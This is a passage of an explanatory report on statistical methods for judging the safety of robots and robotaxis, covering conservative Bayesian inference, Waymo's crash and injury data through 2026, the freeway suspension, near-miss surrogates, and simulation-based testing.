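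*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for self-driving cars. The assessor starts with the very low death rate that the engineers aimed for, ε, and a prior confidence, θ, that they achieved it. After n hours or miles without a death, the assessor works out how confident to be in a weaker claim, that the death rate is no higher than b.

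Infinitely many priors give probability θ to rates at or below ε. To find the worst, consider what a clean record does. It favours low rates, because they make a clean record more likely. The least helpful place for the probability θ is therefore exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, does most damage just above b. A system with that rate fails the claim, but only just, so it is the unsafe system most likely to produce a clean record by luck. The worst prior therefore has only two points, much like the hospital officer's good and poor robots. The assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean hours is at least

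θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Take the robot fleet again. The engineers aimed for one death in a billion hours, and the company wants to claim no more than one in 10 million. A robot exactly at the goal would get through 20 million hours without a death with probability 0.98, and one just above the claimed limit with probability 0.135. If the assessor was 80% confident in the goal beforehand, the result is

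(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.135) ≈ 0.97

An assessor who started with 10% confidence would end up at only 45%, with the same robots and the same record.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Kalra and Paddock's, using an example in which engineers aimed for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets that goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million for an assessor who starts out just under 50% confident.

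Driving 69 million miles without a death is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would do so about 47% of the time. The clean record therefore roughly doubles the odds that the car meets the goal, from 9 to 1 (90% confidence) to 19 to 1 (95%). The rest of the confidence is what the assessor started with. An assessor who was already 95% confident would not need any miles of driving data.

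Under this method, the assessor also can't become confident that the car is better than the goal, however far it drives without a death, because the prior statements don't rule out a rate exactly at the goal. A single death raises the mileage needed in the 90% example from 69 million to about 1.6 billion, whereas the ordinary confidence bound needs about 435 million. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in a million billion miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. With one death, the least favourable prior puts the probability θ at this minimum instead of at the goal, because a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone. Raising the assumed minimum to one death in a thousand billion miles would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles.

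Zhao and colleagues warn that each quantity has its own worst prior, and that using one meant for a different quantity makes the estimate too optimistic. In the 80% example above, the prior that minimises confidence in the claim implies 8.6 expected deaths a year at 2 billion hours. The worst prior for expected deaths assigns the unsafe robot a lower rate, which fits the clean record better, and implies about 10.5.

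Less demanding claims require a manageable number of miles. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a vehicle on a farm or industrial site that must fail no more than once in 1,000 miles, with a goal of no more than once in 10,000. With 90% prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough. Many common minor harms caused by robots are in this range.

### Where could 90% confidence come from?

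A robot foundation model has no written design that engineers can check line by line, so it is hard to justify being 90% confident in it before it has been used. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the parts of the machine that are not learned. Many self-driving cars, for example, have a simple separate system that detects danger and brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify this system by conventional methods. An assessor could then find what share of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to have no safety faults over long use, and lower that figure somewhat to allow for doubts about the data. Simulation runs without failures could raise it again.

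The goal is so strict that it is hard to verify even for earlier cars. A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have one death in about 9 billion miles. By the rule of three, showing that even one earlier car had met that goal would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, so no developer can show that nine out of ten earlier cars met it. An assessor can get the 90% from past records only for a simple, widely used component with a far longer record than any car, and then has to argue that the component prevents nearly all fatal accidents.

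A developer's track record offers some evidence about a new product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other evidence, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten would give 11/12, or about 92%. But this assumes that the new product is the same kind of thing as the old ones, and they knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. It also assumes that someone has confirmed the ten successes. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting the relevant data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

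Many robots also lack an obvious safe state. A car can usually pull over, but a robot that has lifted a patient halfway out of bed can't make the situation safe by cutting its motors. A monitor for that robot would have to recognise a bad grip or a frightened patient and respond sensibly, which may require the same learned abilities it is meant to check. It's hard to see how anyone could defend 90% today for a general-purpose robot in a home. In the car example, an assessor who can defend only 10% needs almost seven times as much clean driving.

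### Carrying evidence to a new version or place

The calculations so far assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover software updates and moves from one city to another, so that an assessor can give the old miles partial weight. The weight depends on how probable the assessor thinks it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is certain of this, the old miles count in full. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death in addition to the 69 million old miles. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more, which exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed on its own.

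The two cases start from different beliefs, which explains the seemingly absurd last result. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version met the goal, but has said only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If there are independent reasons for confidence in the new version, the assessor should state them, and the required mileage will fall.

Surprisingly, past a certain point, more accident-free driving by the old version lowers confidence in the new one. With 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the least favourable prior gives a 70% chance that both versions just meet the goal, a 10% chance that both are slightly worse than human drivers, and a 20% chance that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. The table shows what the formula gives before the new version has driven at all.

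| Old version's miles without a death | Confidence that the new version is as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 100 million | 75% |
| 1 billion | 76% |
| 10 billion | 54% |
| 20 billion | 28% |

At first, miles without a death make it less likely that both versions are unsafe. But a car that only just met the goal would average about one death in 9 billion miles, so after 20 billion miles without one, the old version seems much safer than its goal. It becomes more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and under this prior an almost perfect old version always comes with an unsafe new one.

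The calculation has to allow for the bottom row because the assessor's two statements didn't rule it out, even though it would be odd to believe that the new version could be dangerous only if the old one had been nearly perfect. The decline in confidence is also slow. Confidence peaks at about 77% after some 350 million miles and drops below the original 70% only after nearly 4 billion. "Probably no worse than before" is a weaker statement than it sounds, so an assessor who relies on it should also say something directly about the new version.

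*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) does this for the same car in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. It counts driving in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and the aim is to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 of them. The assessor is 80% confident, separately for each season, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that the rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The 90% is based on difficult scenarios making up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter, but it is a judgement, because no formula converts those percentages into a probability.

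In this example, 1,000 old winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 new summer ones, so each winter scenario counts for about an eighth of a summer one. Winter scenarios count for less as they accumulate. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence is 84.4% with no winter driving and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving would add little, so a developer can't assume that 10,000 winter scenarios would replace 1,200 summer ones.

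The example is also favourable because the move was to easier conditions and the software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work. For a robot whose developer replaces its model every month, an eighth may be too generous, and the assessor would first have to justify 90% confidence that each update did no harm.

### When failures are not independent

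Every calculation so far has assumed that hours or miles are independent trials, which is often wrong for robots. *Physical AI* notes that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Ten hours of moving the same boxes along the same aisle give a robot fewer than ten independent chances to reveal a fault. In the extreme case, where all ten hours either go well or go wrong together, 20 million hours count as only 2 million trials. The rule of three then gives an upper limit ten times as high, or 3,000 deaths a year for the expanded fleet.

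For some faults, the number of independent trials is much smaller still. Suppose a flaw shows up only in an extreme heat wave, and the fleet has been through one. For this flaw, the 20 million hours count as a single trial. After one clean trial, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out very little.

An assessor may merely suspect that failures are linked. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cover this doubt. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000. If the assessor treats every use as independent, each clean test raises confidence in the claim toward certainty. If the assessor gives any probability to failures coming in clusters, confidence rises at first but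 then falls as clean tests accumulate.

A system that just met its reliability goal would probably have failed at least once in several hundred thousand tests. A less reliable system whose failures come in clusters might not have, because the tests may have fallen in a long quiet period between clusters. The longer the run without failures, the better the clustering explanation fits. In practice, an unbroken run of successes can also mean that the tests were too easy or that the program checking the results missed failures.

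Confidence levels off instead of declining if there is some chance that the system has no faults at all, as there might be with a very simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% probability of clustering, confidence levels off at about 87.5% under Salako and Zhao's formula. This exception doesn't apply to complex learned software, because nobody expects such software to be free of faults.

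A few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would. If a robot occasionally drops a tray, with thousands of successful trips in between, its failures evidently don't all come in clusters, and a long enough record can then show that they are rare. However, each failure also greatly increases the amount of testing needed. A company that reports no failures of any kind in millions of hours should check whether its logs would have recorded them.

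Logs also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned movement. It can intervene when there is no danger, or fail to intervene when there is. They found that when a log counts failures without separating the two, even an attempt to use it conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed two dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if the monitor had missed four dangers. Overly optimistic claims matter more if a developer uses them to decide how fast to expand a fleet, as in a method called confidence bootstrapping.

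## What happened to these arguments once robotaxis had driven hundreds of millions of miles?

Robotaxis are the only kind of physical AI with enough recorded use to check these calculations. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. On city streets, they clearly injure people less often than average human drivers, and there is now strong evidence that they seriously injure people less often too. The evidence on deaths is still inconclusive, and the mileage was little help in predicting the trouble the cars had on freeways in 2026.

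### From one million miles to 271 million

Waymo's cars completed their first million driverless miles in January 2023. They had been in 20 incidents and nobody was hurt, according to the transport journalist Hawkins. This proved little, because a driver with the human rate of injury crashes would have about a 6% chance of covering a million miles without an injury crash. Waymo's researchers put that rate at 2.78 per million miles later that year.

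By December 2023, Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles and had three injury crashes, all minor, according to a Verge article reposted by techyes (2023). Human drivers would have had about 20, so Waymo's rate was 85% lower. With only three crashes, the 95% interval ran from 56% to 97% lower, but even 56% would be a large improvement. Data with about 60 times as many injury crashes now show an 82% reduction, close to the original estimate. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in injuries. Waymo needed far fewer miles because the difference was much larger.

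The same 7.1 million miles provided almost no evidence about serious injuries. Average drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. At that rate, they would average about 1.5 such crashes in 7.1 million miles, with about a 22% chance of having none.

By January 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 56.7 million miles, enough to show a statistically clear difference in serious injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, found that their rate of serious crashes was 85% lower than that of human drivers. Kusano works for Waymo, and Waymo warned that this result rested on few events. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven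 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Waymo now regularly updates a public safety hub. The percentages in its September 2026 update, which covers all 271.3 million miles, imply the following counts. The intervals assume the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from average drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
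| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction in serious crashes is the largest and the least certain. The implied count of serious crashes was already three in Waymo's figures to December 2025, so the cars apparently drove another 100 million miles without a fourth. Average drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. However, the hub counts a crash as serious only if police reported it as serious, and lists it as unknown if Waymo can't get the police report before publication, so some recent cases may be missing.

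The Machine Record lists six more crashes between July and mid-November 2026 in which someone was reportedly seriously hurt. Another driver seems to have triggered each one, though this is mostly Waymo's own account. If police classed all six as serious, the total would rise to nine. Assuming the fleet kept up its recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, average drivers would have had about 75 such crashes over the same distance, so the reduction would be 88% instead of 95%.

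Figures for single cities need more care. The hub reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Average drivers would have had about ten over Waymo's Los Angeles mileage, so a count of zero there is strong evidence. Zero in Atlanta is weaker evidence, because average drivers would have had only about two over Waymo's mileage there, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

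### How researchers calculate the human rate

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and official estimates of traffic in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They then weight each part of a city according to how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

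They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi company's record is like one of those drivers' records. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's crash rate with the number of crashes per mile for all drivers would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

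Unreported crashes are harder to handle. Robotaxi companies have to report even alleged injuries, but NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so if human drivers under-report those crashes too, Waymo looks worse than it should.

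The human rate isn't adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody has good figures on how many miles such people drive.

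### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has checked the company's results with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property, cases where a person was driving and events that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. They then read the accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736.

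This test is subjective, but counting the "maybe" cases worked against the robotaxis, as did not adjusting for crashes that human drivers fail to report. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that counted under the test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash reports, so it is a check on the analysis more than on the data.

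Thirty-one of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured. This can explain part of the reduction in injuries, but not why crashes without injuries were also 63% less frequent.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%). This figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 88% below the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its hub reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the human rate.

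The two sources differ more over San Francisco than over Phoenix. In Phoenix, Waymo's hub lists 1.95 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues report 1.33, and Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains the whole gap. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27, and the same correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

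The hub reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Compared with the institute's human rate, the Waymo rate on the hub would be only 47% lower. The cars come out safer in both comparisons. Comparing drivers on the same streets seems fairer, but it makes the result depend more on the company's statistical model.

### What the deaths show

There appear to have been three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, though there seems to be no complete official count:

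- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. A passenger in another car died.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. A second car then hit the fallen rider and drove off, according to the crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.
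- In Dallas in August 2026, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

Particle News called the Tempe crash the third fatal one in the country. That count may include the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, or this list may be missing a case.

All three crashes should count, even though someone else seems to have caused them, because the human death rate also includes careful drivers whose cars were hit by someone else. Leaving out such cases for Waymo alone would make its cars look safer than they are.

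Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two that were publicly known by June 2026. This suggests that Waymo's rate is two-thirds lower, but the 95% interval runs from 96% lower to 20% higher. At the human rate, there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance.

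The comparison may also make Waymo look safer than it is. In the institute's data, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow roads are less likely to be fatal. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate.

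The fleet must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026, but that figure applies to a fleet that has killed nobody, and reaching it would show only that the fleet was no deadlier than average. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles, and with three, about 710 million. The institute's human death rate is about twice the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because the institute counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each car.

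The miles also come from many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant software changes make firm conclusions difficult. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast, but the newest version could still be less safe than the average one.

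### The freeway suspension of 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled almost 3,900 cars over the problem, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It gradually resumed the rides from late July.

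On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that in a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all freeway rides but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

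Waymo said that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would add nothing to any of the crash counts above. The regulator acted on these incidents, which could have killed a construction worker, without waiting for a death.

The 95% reduction in serious crashes applies only to surface streets. The hub doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers on freeways, because the company has driven too few miles there. Some abilities probably carry over to freeways, such as noticing that the car in front is braking. Recognising a closed lane at high speed may be a different problem, and more miles on city streets would do little to show whether the cars can do it.

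Even freeway miles could be the wrong measure of exposure. If the cars met a construction closure only once in 10,000 miles, a million uneventful miles would include only about 100 chances to enter one by mistake. By the rule of three, 100 closures without an error would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%. The three cars near Burlingame probably shouldn't count as three independent failures, since they entered the same closure and presumably ran similar software.

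The incidents show that the corrections made after May were not enough. They don't show that Waymo's freeway driving is more dangerous than a human driver's, because people also drive into construction zones and nobody seems to have compared the rates. Inferring from the cars' excellent record in cities that the updated cars were safe on freeways was the step in the argument with the least evidence.

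### What a car does after a crash

Crash rates also give little information about how a machine behaves after something goes wrong. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi dragged the person about 20 feet, which Teoh and colleagues say probably made the injuries worse. Cruise also allegedly withheld video of the dragging. The company stopped driverless operations that month, and the institute's study describes the crash as one of two that were enough to shut down self-driving programmes.

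As in the Dallas crash three years later, another vehicle threw a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi. Even an excellent driver might not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but the dragging was a separate failure. It happened because the robotaxi pulled over, which is usually sensible after a collision but not when someone is trapped under the car.

An injury count would record one crash whether the car stopped at once or dragged the person down the street. Assessing the car's response requires knowing how often it adds to the harm after hitting someone, and there are few cases to learn from. Waymo's hub lists only seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles. Even if the cars responded perfectly in all seven, the exact formula would allow a failure rate of up to 35%.

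Other harms don't involve a crash. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. According to thevergetoday's repost of a Verge article on Waymo's data, such delays rarely appear in the federal reports. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, none of the rates above would include the death.

### Other robotaxis and other robots

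Other robotaxi companies have much less public data. Teoh and colleagues attribute 41 driverless crashes serious enough for a police report to Cruise, compared with Waymo's 64, but they couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. Cruise's rate would have been about the same as the study's human average if its cars had driven 10 million miles, and twice as high if they had driven 5 million. The institute found ten comparable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and ten for all remaining companies together, including those with a supervisor in the car. So the finding that robotaxis are safer than human drivers applies only to Waymo.

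Applying Waymo's percentages to other kinds of robot would be an even bigger extrapolation. Nearly half of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where it had 15 crashes compared with an expected 404. Its cars have a large advantage there because they are never drunk or distracted and can see in all directions at once. A robot that lifts patients has no comparable source of easy gains, and its most serious errors may come from misjudging how hard to pull.

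Waymo's experience is more useful as a guide to how evidence accumulates. Its early injury figures turned out to be accurate, so a robot maker with a few dozen minor injuries on record can learn a lot about minor injuries if it reports them all and publishes its operating hours. Evidence about serious harm takes much longer to accumulate. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's mileage equals about 11 million hours of driving. AgiBot's 100 supermarket robots would together need about 30 years to work that many hours.

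Robot makers would also need a human injury rate for comparison. Waymo could use decades of police reports and traffic surveys, but no similar record shows how often people injure someone per hour of stacking shelves or helping a patient out of bed. A hospital could start such a record before its first robot arrives by logging injuries and working hours on the wards where it plans to use the robot.

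## Can near misses, simulations and laboratory tests stand in for accidents?

A robot maker that would have to wait decades for enough serious accidents can count something more frequent instead, such as hard braking, dropped loads or failures in a simulator. Safety researchers call this a surrogate measure. It relies on a simple relationship:

rate of harm = rate of close calls × chance that a close call ends in harm

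Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots brakes hard 2,000 times a month to avoid people, and one such stop in 100,000 ends in a serious injury. The fleet would then seriously injure someone about once every four years. This estimate holds only if the one-in-100,000 rate is measured accurately and stays the same. If an update makes the robots brake earlier and more often, hard stops could double while injuries fall. The estimate also leaves out injuries that happen without a hard stop, such as when a robot hits a person it never detected.

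### Heinrich's triangle

H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed the best-known link between minor and serious accidents in 1931. He estimated that for every serious injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle and conclude that preventing small accidents will prevent serious ones in proportion.

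Waymo's record allows a rough test of whether minor crashes can be used to estimate serious ones. By the figures on its safety hub, about one in 18 injury crashes involving average human drivers is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would include about ten serious ones, but the hub's percentages imply three, so the estimate would be more than three times too high. If the ratio did hold for Waymo, chance would produce a count that low less than 1% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if police classed all six of the later crashes as serious, because the ratio would then predict about 13 serious crashes and the count would be nine.

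The opposite error would be more dangerous. About a fifth of Ohio's robot-related injury claims were for overexertion, while most of the deaths in Layne's study happened because a robot moved into the person. Lighter robot parts would reduce the overexertion claims without preventing those deaths. The triangle is easier to defend for a single cause. For example, light contact between a robot arm and a person may help predict heavy contact by the same arm in the same task.

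### Human takeovers of self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually have a person behind the wheel to take control if needed. California requires them to report each takeover, called a disengagement. Disengagements are far more common than serious crashes, and many are near misses, so researchers have often used them to track safety.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared about 20 takeovers per million miles for the leading self-driving cars with 1.9 crashes per million miles for American drivers. They wrote that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than people, though they acknowledged criticism that the takeover rate was biased. By the end of that year, Waymo's driverless cars had an injury crash rate 85% below that of human drivers. Because a takeover isn't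 a crash, comparing the two rates gave little idea of how the best cars would perform.

Zhao and colleagues explain why the link between driver takeovers and crashes is unreliable. A driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable or because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. In other cases neither the driver nor the car notices a danger, and luck prevents a crash. The link also changes as the car improves, because a driver who rarely has to step in pays less attention.

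Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles and an alert driver catches 99 of them. A better version makes only 20, but its bored driver catches 18. Takeovers have fallen by 82%, but uncaught errors have doubled from one to two per million miles. The better version might still be safer without a driver, but the takeover rate alone wouldn't establish that either.

Zhao and colleagues earlier used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast takeovers. They consider such forecasts useful for planning road tests but advise against using them to judge safety. A downward trend in takeovers doesn't mean every update is an improvement, and a forecast made just after a bad update will be too optimistic until failures start to appear.

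### Extrapolating from close calls to collisions

Traffic engineers use a more direct measure, the conflict, in which two road users come so close in space and time that a small change would have made them collide. They can measure a conflict by the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, with zero meaning a collision.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extrapolates from small gaps to zero. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. An analyst picks a threshold, such as one second, and studies how quickly gaps below it become rarer as they shrink. For a wide range of processes, the chance that a close call goes beyond the threshold by more than y seconds is approximately

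(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale and ξ is the shape, which determines how quickly the most extreme cases become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Imagine a warehouse that records 100 gaps of under a second in a year, with σ equal to 0.2 seconds. A collision means going one full second past the threshold, so y is 1. The expected number of collisions then depends heavily on the shape:

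| Shape (ξ) | Expected collisions a year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0.7 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With only 100 close calls, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these four cases reliably. With 1,000 close calls, it would fall to about 0.03. The method can therefore estimate collision risk from a year without collisions, but the range of uncertainty may run from almost no collisions to several.

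More data on close calls won't help predict collisions if the two come from different processes. A robot may brake a little late for people it sees, which produces a smooth range of small gaps, but hit someone at full speed on the rare occasion its camera misses them. The gaps contain no information about the people the camera misses. Before relying on the method for more serious collisions, the warehouse could use it to predict light bumps, which are common enough to count, and compare the prediction with the count.

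### Precursors of nuclear accidents

Nuclear regulators have to judge the risk of damage to a reactor core, which almost never happens. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that studies precursors, meaning events that removed some of a plant's protection against core damage. For each event, analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

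Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The core will be damaged only if the diesel generators fail (probability 0.01) and a back-up cooling system then fails too (probability 0.05). The conditional probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

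A hospital could do the same with a robot that lifts patients. Say its grip slips 12 times in a year. The robot's force sensor fails to stop a slip from getting worse one time in 20, and a nurse standing by fails to catch the patient one time in five. Each slip then had a 1% chance of ending in a fall, so the year's 12 slips amount to 0.12 expected falls. That is much more informative than "no falls this year", and it lets the hospital estimate that sending the nurse away would raise the expected number of falls to 0.6.

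The calculation depends on knowing how well the remaining safeguards work. Nuclear plants have detailed models of their pumps and valves, with failure data for many of them, but a robot foundation model has no comparable list of parts. Multiplying the probabilities also makes a fall look far too unlikely if the safeguards tend to fail together.

To treat the Waymos' entry into the freeway closure near Burlingame as a precursor to an accident, an analyst would need to know how likely it was that a worker would be in the cars' path and that the cars would fail to stop.

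### Making rare events common in a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can create close calls instead of waiting for them. They can still estimate the real-world accident rate through importance sampling, in which they make dangerous conditions more common and then give each resulting accident less weight.

Suppose a delivery robot hits someone on one in ten trips over a wet floor and never on a dry one, and one trip in 1,000 crosses a wet floor. The true rate is one collision in 10,000 trips. An engineer who simulates ordinary trips would need about 500,000 of them to see 50 collisions. If half the simulated trips have wet floors, 1,000 trips will produce about 50. Wet floors are now 500 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts for 1/500:

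50 × (0.001 / 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0001

The engineer gets the right answer from a five-hundredth of the runs, but setting the weights requires knowing how often real floors are wet. If the true figure is one trip in 100, the robot is ten times as dangerous as calculated. A single collision on a dry floor would also raise the estimate about twentyfold, because the engineer has made dry trips rarer than in reality, which gives that collision a weight of about two.

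Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to traffic, where the number of possible situations is enormous. In their simulator, other cars mostly behave as recorded drivers do. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. They trained the network only on moments when something risky was happening, which in one experiment were less than 1% of the time steps.

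The first test used a simulated self-driving car on 400 metres of two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 300 runs with the dangerous drivers. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate and on the rates for different types of crash. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic, but 91,000 with the dangerous drivers, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the method with dangerous drivers needed about 940 times fewer runs.

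Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic that its software treated as real. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million to reach the same precision.

These results largely remove the need to wait for accidents, but only for hazards the simulator contains. Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean that their estimates match those from ordinary simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic. They focused on other vehicles and the layout of the road, and left conditions such as weather and temporary road changes for later. A car that drove into construction zones, as Waymo's did in 2026, could therefore have done very well in their test.

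### Simulators learned from video

A conventional simulator calculates movements from the laws of physics, which works better for cars on a road than for a robot folding a towel. Several recent studies use world models instead.

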